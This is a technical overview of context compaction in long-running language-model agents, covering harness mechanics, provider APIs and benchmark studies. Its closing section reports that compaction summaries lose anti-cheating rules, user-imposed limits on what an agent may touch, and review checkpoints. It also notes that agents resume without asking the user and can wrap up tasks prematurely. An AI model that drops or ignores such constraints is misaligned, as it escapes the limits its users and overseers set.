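# Context compaction and self-summarization in long-running language model agents

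## What compaction is and why long-running agents need it

Context compaction lets a language model agent keep working after the record of its task has grown too long for the model to process. A program has a language model summarize the older part of the record, then replaces that part with the summary. Usually the model that does the work also writes the summary, hence the name self-summarization. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code use compaction in long sessions.

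### The agent loop

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, including both the input and the model's answer. The context is the text in a particular call, such as instructions, messages and tool results. It may fill a small part of the window or nearly all of it.

An agent consists of a model and a harness, the program that builds the context for each model call and runs the tools. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two interact in OpenAI's Codex. The harness sends the model its instructions, a description of the available tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends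 the output to the context and calls the model again. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

The model retains nothing between these calls. Its weights, the numbers that training fixed, do not change during the session, so its only record of the session is the text in the current context. Codex therefore sends the whole history with every request. OpenAI's interface lets a program refer to an earlier response stored on the server, but Codex does not use this option, partly because some customers do not allow OpenAI to store their data. Even with that option, the model would still need the history in its context. Providers also cache the computation for the opening text that a request shares with the previous one. This keeps the computation for a long session from growing with the square of its length, but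 it adds no memory beyond the text in the context.

Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* likens the window to "working memory". The comparison is apt for capacity but can mislead about control, since the harness determines most of what enters and leaves the window.

### Why the context fills up

Tool results account for most of the growth in many tasks. In *Context engineering*, a tutorial for Anthropic's developers, Isabella He (2026) ran an agent to compare eight review documents, each about 41,000 tokens long, on the organisms that biologists use to study aging. The context held 1,058 tokens at the first call, 166,043 after the agent read four of the documents, and 332,821 after it read the other four. By the fifth and last call, which produced the comparison, the context held 335,279 tokens, of which 96.3% were file contents and 1.7% were the model's own reasoning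 text.

The run finished because the model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, has a window of one million tokens. On a model with a 200,000-token window, the service would have refused the fourth call and the task would have stopped without an answer. (This is a projection from the same run; she did not repeat the task on a smaller model.) Earendil's *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026), an account of the coding agent Pi by the company that makes it, describes the same failure, in which the history outgrows the window and the next request returns an error. On Anthropic's models since Claude 4.5, the service also accepts requests that leave too little room for the reply, then cuts off the answer when the window is full. Retrying does not help in either case, because the next request would contain the same history and more.

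Larger context windows postpone the need for compaction. Breunig (2026) recalls in *The State of Context Engineering* that when Google's Gemini 1.5 raised the maximum from roughly 128,000 tokens to a million in 2024, many developers expected to "just put everything in the context". Meta's Llama 4 Scout later offered ten million, but it was hard to run and never caught on. Several of Anthropic's recent models have windows of a million tokens, and the agent with the eight documents used a third of that in five calls. An agent that works for a day can use many times the full million.

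### Context rot

Accuracy can also drop as the context grows, even when there is plenty of room left and everything the model needs is still in the context. Researchers call this context rot.

The name became common with Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a study of 18 models by a company that works on retrieval software and so has a commercial interest in short contexts. The researchers kept the task fixed and varied only the amount of text around it. In the basic test, they hid one sentence in a long text and asked a question that only it answered, at eight lengths and eleven positions. Performance fell as the text got longer in every experiment. It fell faster when the question resembled the hidden sentence less closely, and also when the researchers added distractors, which are sentences on the same topic that do not answer the question. For example, if the question was about the best writing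 advice from a college classmate, a distractor gave a college professor's advice. The hidden sentence's position made no notable difference. The study tested models from mid-2025, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, and finding a sentence in a static text is very different from an agent's work.

Tests with agents in 2026 also found that performance falls as the context grows, with large differences between models. In *LOCA-bench* (2026), most models solved more than 70% of tasks when the description of their environment took 8,000 tokens, but accuracy dropped quickly as the description grew. The strongest commercial models ended up two to three times as accurate as the open ones. But a longer description also gives the agent more to search through, so this design does not separate length from difficulty as cleanly as Chroma's. In *AgentLongBench* (2026), Grok-4.1 kept its score above 50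 up to two million tokens, while GPT-4.1 fell below 30 at one million.

In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran four open models on three benchmarks of difficult search questions and sorted the runs by how they ended. Early in a run, wrong answers were usually confident. As the context grew, but long before the window was full, more and more runs ended with the model declaring the question unanswerable or offering a guess that its own reasoning marked as doubtful. On BrowseComp, whose questions demand long web searches, 58.2% of the runs of the model GLM-4.7 ended this way. Such endings were common even among failures on questions that the same model usually got right. Telling the model to keep searching only lowered the figure to 57.8%. Among runs of similar length, the rate of such endings depended on how much of the context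 recorded failed attempts.

When the harness compacted the context by summarizing it each time it reached a set length, those inconclusive endings fell to 1.4% of GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs and accuracy rose from 33.8% to 49.0%. Average accuracy over the three benchmarks rose from 51.8% to 60.4%. The agent also made more tool calls per question, 62.8 instead of 27.7, and 41.6% of the runs now reached the turn limit without an answer. Xia and colleagues therefore regard compaction as a way of using more computation on a question, because a model keeps searching when its context no longer holds a long record of failures. They left out closed models, whose makers encrypt the reasoning that the analysis depends on, so the result may not carry over to the strongest systems.

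Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, disputes that context length is the cause of agents' failures on longer tasks. If an agent gets each step right independently with probability *r*, it completes a task of *H* dependent steps with probability *r* to the power *H*. An agent that is right 95% of the time completes ten steps in about 60% of cases and fifty steps in about 8%, whatever the length of its context. Mittal gave nine models the same sequences of operations in different forms. With one operation per turn and the full history in view, the log-odds of success fell by 0.44 with each doubling of the number of steps. With a shortened history, they fell by 0.69. With all operations in a single message, they fell by 0.40, which is statistically indistinguishable from the full-history result.

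This is weaker evidence than the headline suggests. The tasks are synthetic, with at most 32 operations in this comparison, and the models are mostly small or old (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku). The write-up is also careless in places. For example, Mittal counts eight of nine models near the ceiling on the shortest agent task, but the results show seven. The shortened history consisted of a carried-over state and a window of recent messages, not a summary written by a capable model. Still, the result suggests that removing text can hurt performance more than the shorter context helps.

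*EdgeBench* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a much stronger model. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on 42 long tasks, once with a 200,000-token window and once with a million-token window, and could keep files and notes outside the window in both cases. It scored 5.8 points higher with the larger window after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve. Shorter contexts are therefore not always better. The window's hard limit makes reducing the context unavoidable in a long enough session, but whether reducing it earlier helps depends on the model and on what has accumulated in the context.

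### Compaction and its alternatives

Compaction replaces older parts of the context with a shorter, model-written summary so that the session can continue. The compaction summary is text or, in some systems, an encrypted item. Some harnesses also keep the recent turns, the last messages before the compaction, word for word. After a compaction in Pi, for example, the context consists of the standing setup, the summary, the recent turns and whatever the user types next.

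Other ways of making room in the context window differ in what they keep. Truncation deletes old messages without replacing them. Clearing tool results removes the output of old tool calls but keeps a record of the calls, so the agent can repeat one if it needs the data. Retrieval moves the full history to an external store and brings back pieces of it when a search finds them relevant. Starting afresh from files empties the context and gives a new agent the documents that the old one left.

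Each method has a typical drawback. In *LOCA-bench*, agents that had lost text to truncation had to call the same tools again to recover it, and in *AgentLongBench*, models that kept the history in their context beat versions with added memory systems at most lengths. Unlike truncation, compaction can misstate information as well as lose it, because it writes new text, and the agent then treats the misstatement as history. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes compaction as a prediction about what will matter later, which the summarizing model has to make before anyone knows what the agent will do next.

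Compaction and a fresh start are more alike than their definitions suggest, since both leave the model with a short account of earlier work. Anthropic distinguishes them by whether the same agent continues with a shortened history, as it does after compaction, or a new agent starts with a clean slate, as it does after a reset. Its engineers had found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks early as its context limit approached, which *Scaling Managed Agents* calls "context anxiety". Compaction alone did not fix this, so the engineers added full resets to their harness.

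### From chatbots to provider-run compaction

The idea is older than coding agents. In 2023, researchers working on long chatbot conversations tried recursive summarization, in which the model updates its previous summary with each batch of new messages. That same year, Packer and colleagues proposed MemGPT, which treats the context window like a computer's main memory and moves text between it and outside storage. Chen and colleagues classify MemGPT both as an external memory and as an early scheme that removed text based on simple signals such as its age. They consider such signals brittle because a detail that looks incidental may matter many steps later.

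Coding agents made compaction routine during 2025. In an early version of the Codex command-line tool, which OpenAI released in April, the user had to type a command to compact the conversation. The harness then sent the history to the model with instructions to summarize it and used the reply as the new context. In November, OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) introduced GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max as the company's first model "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows" by means of compaction. OpenAI reported that the model had worked on single tasks for more than 24 hours in internal tests, but did not explain in the announcement what the native training consisted of. The published scores don't isolate the effect of this training. The model scored 77.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, compared with 73.7% for its predecessor, but it ran with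 compaction switched on and at a higher reasoning effort.

In 2026 compaction moved to the companies that serve the models. Bolin reported in January that Codex now compacts automatically through a dedicated OpenAI service, which returns an encrypted item that "preserves the model's latent understanding of the original conversation". Anthropic's equivalent has an identifier dated 12 January 2026, and Anthropic now recommends it as the main strategy for long conversations, including those on models with million-token context windows.

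### One session or several, and for which reader

The definition of compaction leaves open whether a compacted session is still one session. The user sees one session, with a request at the start and a result at the end, but the model works in segments separated by compactions. In each new segment, it has only the summary and perhaps a few recent turns from everything before. The distinction matters in reinforcement learning, where trainers add up reward over a span of steps called an episode. If the whole session is one episode, a good summary shares in the credit for later success, but if each segment is its own episode, the trainers need another way to reward the summary for work that happens after it.

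It is also unclear who the summary is for. Earendil compares a good one to the briefing that one shift gives the next. Pi stores its summaries as plain text, so a user can read them to check what the agent is continuing from, and a different model can use them. Codex receives an item that also lets the agent continue but that its users cannot read.

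## How a compaction works, from trigger to rebuilt context

A compaction starts when the context reaches a set size or when someone requests it, and ends when the model resumes the task from a rebuilt context.

Navid (2025) demonstrated compaction in *Automatic context compaction*, a tutorial for Anthropic's developers. An agent had to process five customer-support tickets, and the harness compacted whenever the input to a call exceeded 5,000 tokens, a limit set low for the demonstration. The seventh call had 5,026 input tokens. The harness let the agent finish its pending tool calls, then requested a summary of the 15 messages so far. The summary listed the task, the two tickets already closed, some facts about the tools and the next step. The harness replaced all 15 messages with this summary, and the agent fetched the third ticket in a call with 2,087 input tokens.

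### The trigger

Most harnesses compact at a fixed threshold somewhat below the window size. They need the margin because the summarization request usually contains the whole history, and the model needs room to write the summary. OpenAI's compact endpoint, for example, accepts only a history that still fits in the model's window.

Claude Code sets its compaction threshold by subtracting the space reserved for the model's answer (up to 20,000 tokens) and a safety margin of 13,000 tokens from the context window. sam-saffron-jarvis worked out this formula from the program's compressed code in *Claude Code compaction deep dive v2.1.68* (2026). With a 200,000-token window and a maximum answer of 8,192 tokens, the threshold is 178,808 tokens, or 89.4% of the window. For a model that can write answers of 20,000 tokens or more, it is 167,000. These figures are unofficial and hold for one version.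 Three months earlier, *Context Compaction Research* (badlogic, 2025), a survey of four coding agents, put Claude Code's trigger at about 95%.

Other systems use simpler rules. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for testing models, compacts at 90% of the context window by default (UK AISI, *Compaction*). Anthropic's threshold mechanism compacts at 150,000 tokens by default and accepts no value below 50,000 (Anthropic, *Compaction*). On a model with a million-token window, that default is 15% of capacity, long before overflow is a danger, so compaction there mainly keeps the context short enough for the model to work well.

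A turn is everything between a user's message and the model's final answer. Pi checks the context size only after a turn ends, so that every request within the turn can reuse the provider's cached computation for the text before it. It compacts mid-turn only if a request fails for lack of space. OpenClaw, another agent harness, also compacts and retries after such a failure. OpenClaw's *Compaction behavior and settings* describes a fallback for when the history is too long even for the summarizer. The summarizer then receives a sample of the history, made up of the newest messages word for word, older user messages, the oldest messages and evenly spaced stretches of the rest, with a note of the size of each gap.

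A careless cut can separate a tool call from its result, so OpenClaw moves the cut to keep the pair together. According to Anthropic's *Context editing*, the compaction built into the company's programming libraries deletes any tool call still waiting for its result before requesting the summary. The model has to issue the call again if it still needs the result.

### The request and the summary

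Harnesses send the summarization request in one of two ways. Codex's local path and Claude Code add the instructions to the end of the existing conversation, which lets the provider reuse its cached computation for the history. Pi instead writes the older messages into a separate request, with a system prompt telling the model that it is a summarization assistant and no longer a coding assistant. This request can't use the conversation's cache, so, as Earendil points out, Pi loses nothing by sending it to a different model. Inspect also lets the developer pick another model for the summary.

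The default prompt on Anthropic's server is a few sentences long. It explains that the summary will replace the history and tells the model to write down "anything that would be helpful, including the state, next steps, learnings etc."

Codex's local prompt is more specific. It tells the model to write a concise "handoff summary for another LLM that will resume the task". The summary should cover progress and key decisions; important context, constraints and user preferences; the remaining steps; and any data, examples or references the next model will need. badlogic copied the prompt from the harness's source code in December 2025, a month before Bolin described Codex's use of OpenAI's compaction service.

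Claude Code's prompt has nine parts:

1. the user's requests and intent
2. technical concepts
3. files and code sections, with snippets
4. errors and how the model fixed them
5. problems solved and still open
6. all user messages, apart from tool results
7. pending tasks
8. the current work, in detail
9. an optional next step

In *Compaction prompt from Claude Code v2.0.69 (yoinked via custom reverse proxy)*, AtlantisPleb (2025) captured the prompt by intercepting the program's traffic. Three months later, sam-saffron-jarvis found the same nine parts in the code. Both extractions are unofficial, but they fit the outline of the summary in Anthropic's guide to Claude Code, *Explore the context window*.

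Much of the prompt guards against the agent drifting from the user's wishes. It emphasizes feedback in which the user told the model to do something differently. If the summary names a next step, the model must quote the latest messages directly, "to ensure there's no drift in task interpretation". The harness turns off extended thinking for this call and limits the output to 20,000 tokens. The prompt still has the model write a chronological analysis of the conversation before the summary.

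Users and developers can change these instructions. Claude Code users can add to the nine-part prompt by typing text after `/compact`, for example to focus the summary on test output. In Anthropic's API, custom instructions replace the default prompt, so a developer who asks only for code snippets and technical decisions loses the default request for next steps. In the newer of Anthropic's two mechanisms, a classifier screens custom instructions first, according to AWS's *Compaction*, Amazon's documentation for the Claude models it hosts. If the classifier flags them, the server returns a refusal and makes no summary.

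A summarization call can also fail because the model refuses, the output hits its limit or the context is too long. If the compaction was automatic, Claude Code then continues with the full history without telling the user, so a request that was near the context limit stays near it. OpenClaw checks the finished summary and can ask for corrections.

### Removing the old context and building the new one

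Anthropic now has two server-side compaction mechanisms. In the older one, threshold compaction, the server writes a summary when the input passes the trigger, then continues the same response from the shortened context. The response starts with a block containing the summary. The application appends the response to its history as usual, and on later requests the server ignores everything before the block.

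In on-demand compaction, whose identifier is dated 4 September 2026, the application decides when to compact. It sends a request that returns only a cryptographically signed summary block. To continue, the application starts the conversation with this block in place of the messages it covers, followed by any turns it wants to keep. The server stores nothing between requests and rejects a block whose text has changed. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommends this mechanism wherever it is available.

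On-demand compaction can also run in the background. Threshold compaction makes the user wait because the server writes the summary in the middle of a request. With a background request, the agent keeps working while the server summarizes the older messages. When the block arrives, the application replaces those messages with it and keeps the turns added in the meantime. In Anthropic's recipe for developers who write their own summarizer, the program updates a running summary in the background so that it is ready when the context fills up. Prompt caching cuts the cost of these updates by about 80%.

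OpenAI's server-side compaction works much like Anthropic's threshold mechanism, but it produces an encrypted item instead of a readable summary. When the context passes a limit the developer has set, the server compacts it, adds the item to the response and continues generating. The separate compact endpoint takes a whole context and returns a new one, which the application must pass on unchanged. The new context can include some of the original items alongside the encrypted one. A developer can also force a compaction in an ordinary request by ending the input with a trigger.

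How compaction is triggered affects which tools the model still has afterwards. If a developer added a tool mid-conversation, OpenAI's automatic compaction keeps the tool's definition inside the encrypted item. Forced compaction does not, so the developer has to supply the tool again. Anthropic's on-demand block can record which tools the application added or removed during the summarized part of the conversation, so the server can restore the same set.

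Codex's local path keeps the most recent user messages word for word, up to 20,000 tokens, but no recent tool results or model answers. After a full compaction, Claude Code discards every message and reloads the system prompt and the project's instruction file (CLAUDE.md) from their original sources. It also restores recently read files, the current plan and any skills (packaged instructions for particular jobs) that the agent has used. It does not restore the general list of available skills, so the agent no longer sees those it had not yet used.

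| System | Kept word for word | Reloaded or carried over | Earlier reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, threshold | Nothing by default; the application can reinsert recent turns | System prompt and tools, which the application resends | Only what the summary mentions |
| Anthropic, on demand | Recent turns, if the application keeps them | The same, plus tool changes | Can stay valid in the kept turns |
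| OpenAI, server-side | User's next message and whatever follows the item | Tools added during the session, latest output settings | Inside the encrypted item |
| OpenAI, compact endpoint | Sometimes items from the old context | Tools and settings that the application resends | Inside the encrypted item |
| Codex, local path (badlogic) | Up to 20,000 tokens of recent user messages | Initial context | Only what the summary mentions |
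| Claude Code (sam-saffron-jarvis, Anthropic) | Nothing after a full compaction | System prompt, CLAUDE.md, memory, tools, recent files, plan, used skills | Only what the summary mentions |
| Pi (Earendil) | About 20,000 tokens of recent messages | System prompt and tools | Only what the summary mentions, for older turns |
| Inspect (UK AISI) | System messages and the original input | Notes that the model saved to files, if it has the memory tool | Only what the summary mentions |

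Providers restrict how applications can reuse reasoning. On Anthropic's recent models, a stored block of reasoning is valid only if the conversation before it has not changed, and compaction changes that conversation by replacing earlier turns with a summary. An application that reinserts recent turns after a threshold compaction must therefore remove their reasoning or let the server drop it. On-demand compaction can keep the reasoning in recent turns under certain conditions. OpenAI's compaction item carries "key prior state and reasoning" forward, but OpenAI does not explain how much of the reasoning it preserves or in what form.

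### Continuing the task

The rebuilt context has to make clear to the model that it is in the middle of a task. Claude Code opens it with a message that the session continues an earlier conversation that ran out of context, followed by the summary. The message also gives the location of the full transcript file, in case the agent needs an exact error message or piece of code. After an automatic compaction, it ends with an instruction to continue the last task "without asking the user any further questions". The agent may therefore act on an error in the summary's account of that task without checking with the user.

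When Codex compacts locally, it introduces the summary with a note attributing it to "another language model" that started on the problem, although the same model usually wrote it. The note also says that the tools are still as that model left them and tells the model reading it to avoid duplicating work.

The first call after a compaction is relatively expensive for its length. The provider can reuse cached computation only up to the point where the summary begins, so it must process the recent turns again even though their text is unchanged. The summarization call also costs money. In AWS's example, it reads 180,000 tokens and writes 3,500, and the call that resumes the work reads 23,000.

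### Who decides when to compact

A token threshold triggers compaction regardless of what the agent is doing, so it can interrupt a half-finished code change or leave a finished task in the context for hours. In a survey, badlogic found anecdotal reports from Claude Code users that the model can "go off the rails" after such an interruption, and that many users prefer to compact by hand before the automatic trigger. Amp, Sourcegraph's coding agent, had no automatic compaction at the time of the survey. Instead, the user stated a goal for the next task, and a second model copied the relevant information into a new conversation. On-demand compaction lets the application choose when to compact, so a support agent's harness could do it after every ten tickets.

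The model could also decide when to compact. LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, tried this with its Deep Agents harness, which otherwise compacts at 85% of the window. *Autonomous context compression* (LangChain, 2026) describes giving the agent a compaction tool and guidance on when to use it, such as at the start of a new task or just after extracting a result from a lot of material. The tool keeps the most recent messages, up to 10% of the available context, and summarizes the rest. Agents rarely used it, and LangChain saw no compactions on Terminal-bench-2, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The agents that did compact in its other tests tended to choose sensible moments. LangChain published no counts, and it had tuned the feature to be conservative, so the result reflects its instructions as well as the models' judgment.

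*Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a more structured version called SelfCompact, which gives the model a summarization tool and a rubric, a short set of conditions for using it. Under the rubric, the model should compact when it has finished a sub-task or is converging on an answer, and hold off when it is in the middle of a derivation or stuck. The harness decides when the model considers compacting by adding the rubric to the end of the context at regular intervals, counted in tokens for mathematics and in tool calls for search. The model checks the conditions, quotes evidence from its own record and answers "compress" or "continue". If it answers "compress", the harness requests a summary and restarts the model with only the original question and that summary. Otherwise, the harness deletes the rubric and the answer, and the run continues.

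Researchers tested SelfCompact on seven open models and six benchmarks without extra training. Four Qwen models solved competition mathematics from IMO-AnswerBench and two rounds of the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament. Three search agents answered questions from BrowseComp, BrowseComp-Plus and DeepSearchQA. In mathematics, the largest gain over no compaction was 18.1 points, from 34.2% to 52.3% accuracy, for Qwen3.5-9B on the February 2026 tournament. But that model used about 93,000 tokens per question with SelfCompact and about 16,000 without compaction, so much of the gain may come from the extra computation. The fairer comparison is with runs that compacted every 16,000 tokens and used a similar total. Averaged over the three mathematics benchmarks, SelfCompact beat those runs by 1.5 to 7.2 points, depending on the model.

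On search tasks, Li and colleagues compared it with a harness that compacts whenever the context reaches 30% of the window. The table gives average accuracy and cost per question across the three search benchmarks, with 150 questions from each.

| Search agent | No compaction | Compaction at 30% | SelfCompact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 36.6%, $0.13 | 41.5%, $0.05 | 46.4%, $0.07 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 54.6%, $0.19 | 59.3%, $0.06 | 63.9%, $0.08 |
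| MiMo-V2-Flash | 48.9%, $0.25 | 54.7%, $0.14 | 59.2%, $0.13 |

SelfCompact cost about half as much as running without compaction, because later calls read a short summary instead of a long history. The researchers also claim that it matches or beats fixed-interval compaction "at a fraction of the token cost". Their search results don't support the claim about cost. SelfCompact was more accurate than compaction at 30%, but it cost more for two of the three agents.

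The rubric accounts for most of the advantage. When the researchers gave GLM-4.7-Flash the tool alone and let it decide at every step, its average fell from 46.4% to 41.0%, about the same as with the fixed threshold. A further analysis suggests why timing matters. The researchers had a small Qwen model work on IMO-AnswerBench with twelve compactions at fixed intervals and compared its answers before and after each one. Wrong answers became correct in 1,486 cases, and correct answers became wrong in 1,009. A hypothetical harness that skipped compaction whenever the current answer was already right would have scored 52.9% instead of 41.4%. No real harness can do this without knowing the answer, so the difference shows the damage from compacting after a correct answer, not a gain that a real harness could expect.

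All seven models are open, and several are small. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest commercial systems may recognize a bad context without a rubric.

### Repeated compactions

The harness compacts a long session many times. Suppose the window holds 200,000 tokens and the harness compacts at 180,000. The fixed instructions take 15,000 tokens, the summary 3,000 and the recent turns 12,000. The first segment begins with only the instructions, so the agent can add 180,000 − 15,000 = 165,000 tokens before the first compaction. Each later segment begins with 15,000 + 3,000 + 12,000 = 30,000 tokens, so the agent can add 150,000 before the next one.

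With six compactions, the agent can do 165,000 + 6 × 150,000 = 1,065,000 tokens of new work. With seven it can do 1,215,000, so a task that generates 1.2 million tokens needs seven. The seven summarization calls read 1.26 million tokens in total, slightly more than all the new work, but this adds little to the total reading of an agent that rereads its context on each of several hundred calls.

Suppose a detail from early in the first segment survives each compaction with probability 0.9, independently of the others. It survives all seven with probability 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. If the probability per compaction is 0.99, that rises to 0.93. A detail from early in the fifth segment goes through only three compactions, so at 0.9 per compaction it survives with probability 0.73. The fixed instructions are not lost this way, because the harness reloads them from the original each time.

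Real compactions are unlikely to be independent. A model that found a detail worth keeping once may well do so again, but a detail about finished work looks less important as the work moves on. In Navid's run, the first summary recorded that a customer named John Williams had reported tracking number 1Z856942470332 as invalid. The second summary, two tickets later, kept his name and complaint but dropped the number. It also replaced the names of the wrong and right products in another customer's complaint with "wrong item received". Both tickets were closed, so the agent lost nothing it needed for the remaining tickets. If either customer had written back, the agent would have had to look the details up again.

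Harnesses treat the old summary differently at the next compaction. OpenClaw rewrites it together with the new messages, instructing the model to replace outdated decisions with later corrections. This keeps the summary short and current, but each rewrite can lose details. Inspect summarizes only the messages that came after the existing summary. If a harness leaves each old summary untouched and adds a new one beside it, a detail from the first segment is summarized only once, so its chance of being kept in the example stays at 0.9. However, each later segment starts with 3,000 more tokens than the one before, so seven compactions allow only 1,152,000 tokens of new work and the task needs an eighth.

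A detail missing from the context may still exist elsewhere. Claude Code points the agent to its full transcript, and Deep Agents stores the whole conversation in files the agent can read. The agent has to realize that something is missing before it looks, which is hard if the summary doesn't mention it. In Navid's run, the agent would at least know from the words "tracking number reported invalid" that there was a number to find.

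## How much of the task survives a summary

The agent in Navid's run could have looked up the missing tracking number because the support system still held the ticket. Other information exists only in the agent's context. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) works out how much a summary can preserve for a reader who has nothing else to consult.

### The summary as a one-way message

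Tirmazi and colleagues model a single compaction as a game. The context consists of separate items, such as variable names, error messages and instructions. A compactor sees all of them and produces a text within a fixed length budget. A question then arrives, and the agent has to answer it from that text alone. In the selection game, the compactor may only keep some of the items, as truncation does. In the generation game, it may write any text that fits, as a model does when it summarizes.

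The generation game is equivalent to a standard problem in communication theory. Alice holds some data and sends one message to Bob, who holds a question that Alice has not seen and can't write back. The smallest budget at which any summarizer can keep its error below a given rate equals the length of the shortest message that lets Bob answer with error below that rate. The proof is short because the summarizer plays Alice's role and the model that later reads the summary plays Bob's. The result is useful because mathematicians already know the minimum message length for many kinds of question, and no summarizer, however capable, can go below it. But a language model may be unable to carry out a method that reaches the minimum in theory.

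A generated summary can take less space than a selection of existing text. Suppose a project has eight files, the agent has edited some of them, and after compaction it must name exactly those. A generated summary can use one bit per file, in a fixed order, to mark each as edited or untouched, which takes 8 bits. A selector can only keep or drop the names of the edited files, and each name takes 3 bits. There are 2⁸ = 256 possible sets of edited files, and the agent can tell them apart only if each leaves a different set of kept names. Eight names allow only 256 sets, so the selector must use them all, including the full list of eight, and therefore needs 8 × 3 = 24 bits in the worst case. For *n* files, the summary takes *n* bits and the selection takes up to *n* log₂ *n*, a tenfold difference at 1,024 files.

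For other questions, summarizing saves little space. Suppose an agent has found 200 outside packages in a repository, and a user will later ask whether any of them is on a list of packages with known security holes. The list could name any package, so the summary has to identify the whole set. If there are about a million possible packages (2²⁰), that takes at least 200 × log₂(2²⁰/200) ≈ 2,470 bits, compared with 4,000 for writing out 200 identifiers of 20 bits each. A Bloom filter, a compact table for checking whether an item is in a set, needs only about 1,900 bits if a 1% false-alarm rate is acceptable. But checking 100 packages that aren't in the repository would then give a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of at least one false alarm.

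An agent could avoid the problem by storing the full history and writing a new summary after each question arrives. For an 800,000-token history on Claude Fable 5, Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that each question would cost $8 for reading the history and $5 for writing a 100,000-token summary, which would take about 26 minutes to write. Their summary is unusually long, but a summary at Claude Code's limit of 20,000 tokens would still cost $1 to write and take about five minutes, which is too slow to repeat for every question.

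They also tested how close a real system comes to the limit. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a list of 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens, and had Anthropic's compaction service replace it with a summary. According to the instructions, the summary would be used only to check whether a given address was on the list. The researchers then asked 200 such questions, half about addresses that were not listed, and ran the test on three samples. The model got 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5% of the answers wrong, no better than guessing. With the full list in its context, it got 2% wrong. A Bloom filter the size of the summary would get about a third wrong.

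The summaries were about 1,800 characters long, less than one bit per address, and described only the kinds of address on the list. At that length, even the best possible method would get about a quarter of the answers wrong. Much of the failure therefore came from how little the model wrote, although its instructions set no length limit. An agent rarely needs to remember 15,000 arbitrary strings, and one that did could save them to a file.

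The theory covers one compaction. Later ones start from the earlier summary and can't restore what it left out, so a single compaction is the best case. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that errors will grow faster than linearly with the number of compactions if the agent can't retrieve the original text, and stay flat if it can. No existing benchmark plots errors against the number of compactions. Most report a final score, which averages the losses and can't show which later question the agent will get wrong.

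### Task scores under early and late compaction

Final scores can still show whether compaction hurts the work as a whole. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, ran four models in OpenCode, an open-source coding harness, on three benchmarks of long tasks. In PaperBench, the agent writes code to replicate a published machine-learning paper. In ProgramBench, it writes source code to reproduce the behavior of a program it can run but not read. In PostTrainBench, it has ten hours and one GPU to improve a small language model.

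The researchers varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest threshold, GPT-5.3-Codex compacted 28 times per run on average, compared with 15 for GPT-5.4 and five for Claude Opus 4.6. At the highest, none averaged more than two. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens, scored about the same at every threshold.

GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest compaction threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens and above, matching the other models. Its ProgramBench scores were flat across thresholds. Across all three benchmarks, its results declined from about eight compactions onward, while GPT-5.4 held steady even after 16 or more. Newer models may write better summaries or have had more practice continuing from one, but Salle and colleagues could not separate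 these explanations. PostTrainBench scores varied too much to support a conclusion, and the fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, rarely compacted.

The flat scores do not rule out a modest loss. The study covered three papers, two programs and six training tasks, with two runs for each setting. Its scores also excluded runs that produced no valid submission. Noise could easily hide a difference as small as the one *EdgeBench* found between window sizes.

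None of the other compaction methods tested at the 160,000-token threshold beat the default, in which the model summarizes its own history. Deleting the model's earlier reasoning before the summary lowered GPT-5.4's PaperBench score from 0.59 to 0.43 but did not hurt Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.3-Codex. Having a smaller model write the summaries hurt both OpenAI models. Saving the full history to a file and giving its location in the summary meant that in principle the agent lost nothing, but this did not help Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

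### Rules that exist only in the context

ProgramBench's instructions contain three rules against cheating. The agent must not copy the original program into its submission, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. These rules appear only in the first message, which OpenCode's summary also replaces. Salle and colleagues had a language model check every summary for the three rules, and a researcher labeled 110 of the summaries by hand. The two agreed closely, and in most disagreements the model counted a rule as present and the researcher counted it as missing.

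On average, the first summary of a run lacked 0.92 of the three rules. The tenth lacked 1.93, and the thirtieth 2.65. OpenCode's prompt explicitly asks for constraints that should persist, but the models differed greatly in how well they complied:

| Model | Compactions per run at 160,000 tokens | Rules missing per summary, out of three | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 0.51 | 0% |
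| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 1.76 | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 27.7 | 2.73 | 80% |

Salle and colleagues attribute the rise in dropped rules over a run to compounding, since each summary builds on one that has already lost rules. Part of the rise probably occurs because the models that compact most often also drop the most rules, so the average for the thirtieth compaction comes mainly from those models.

The same pattern appears in real work. The researchers took 44 sessions between users and Claude Code, each with at least one compaction, and used a language model to extract 269 constraints that the users had stated. The next summary lost 19% of them, or 24.5% according to a second judge, a model from another company. Only 6 of the 96 feature requirements, which specify what to build, were missing. But 14 of the 39 instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, were missing,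 as were 36.8% of the limits on what the agent could touch. Claude Code's nine-part prompt asks for all user messages, so if these sessions used a similar version, the request did not prevent the loss.

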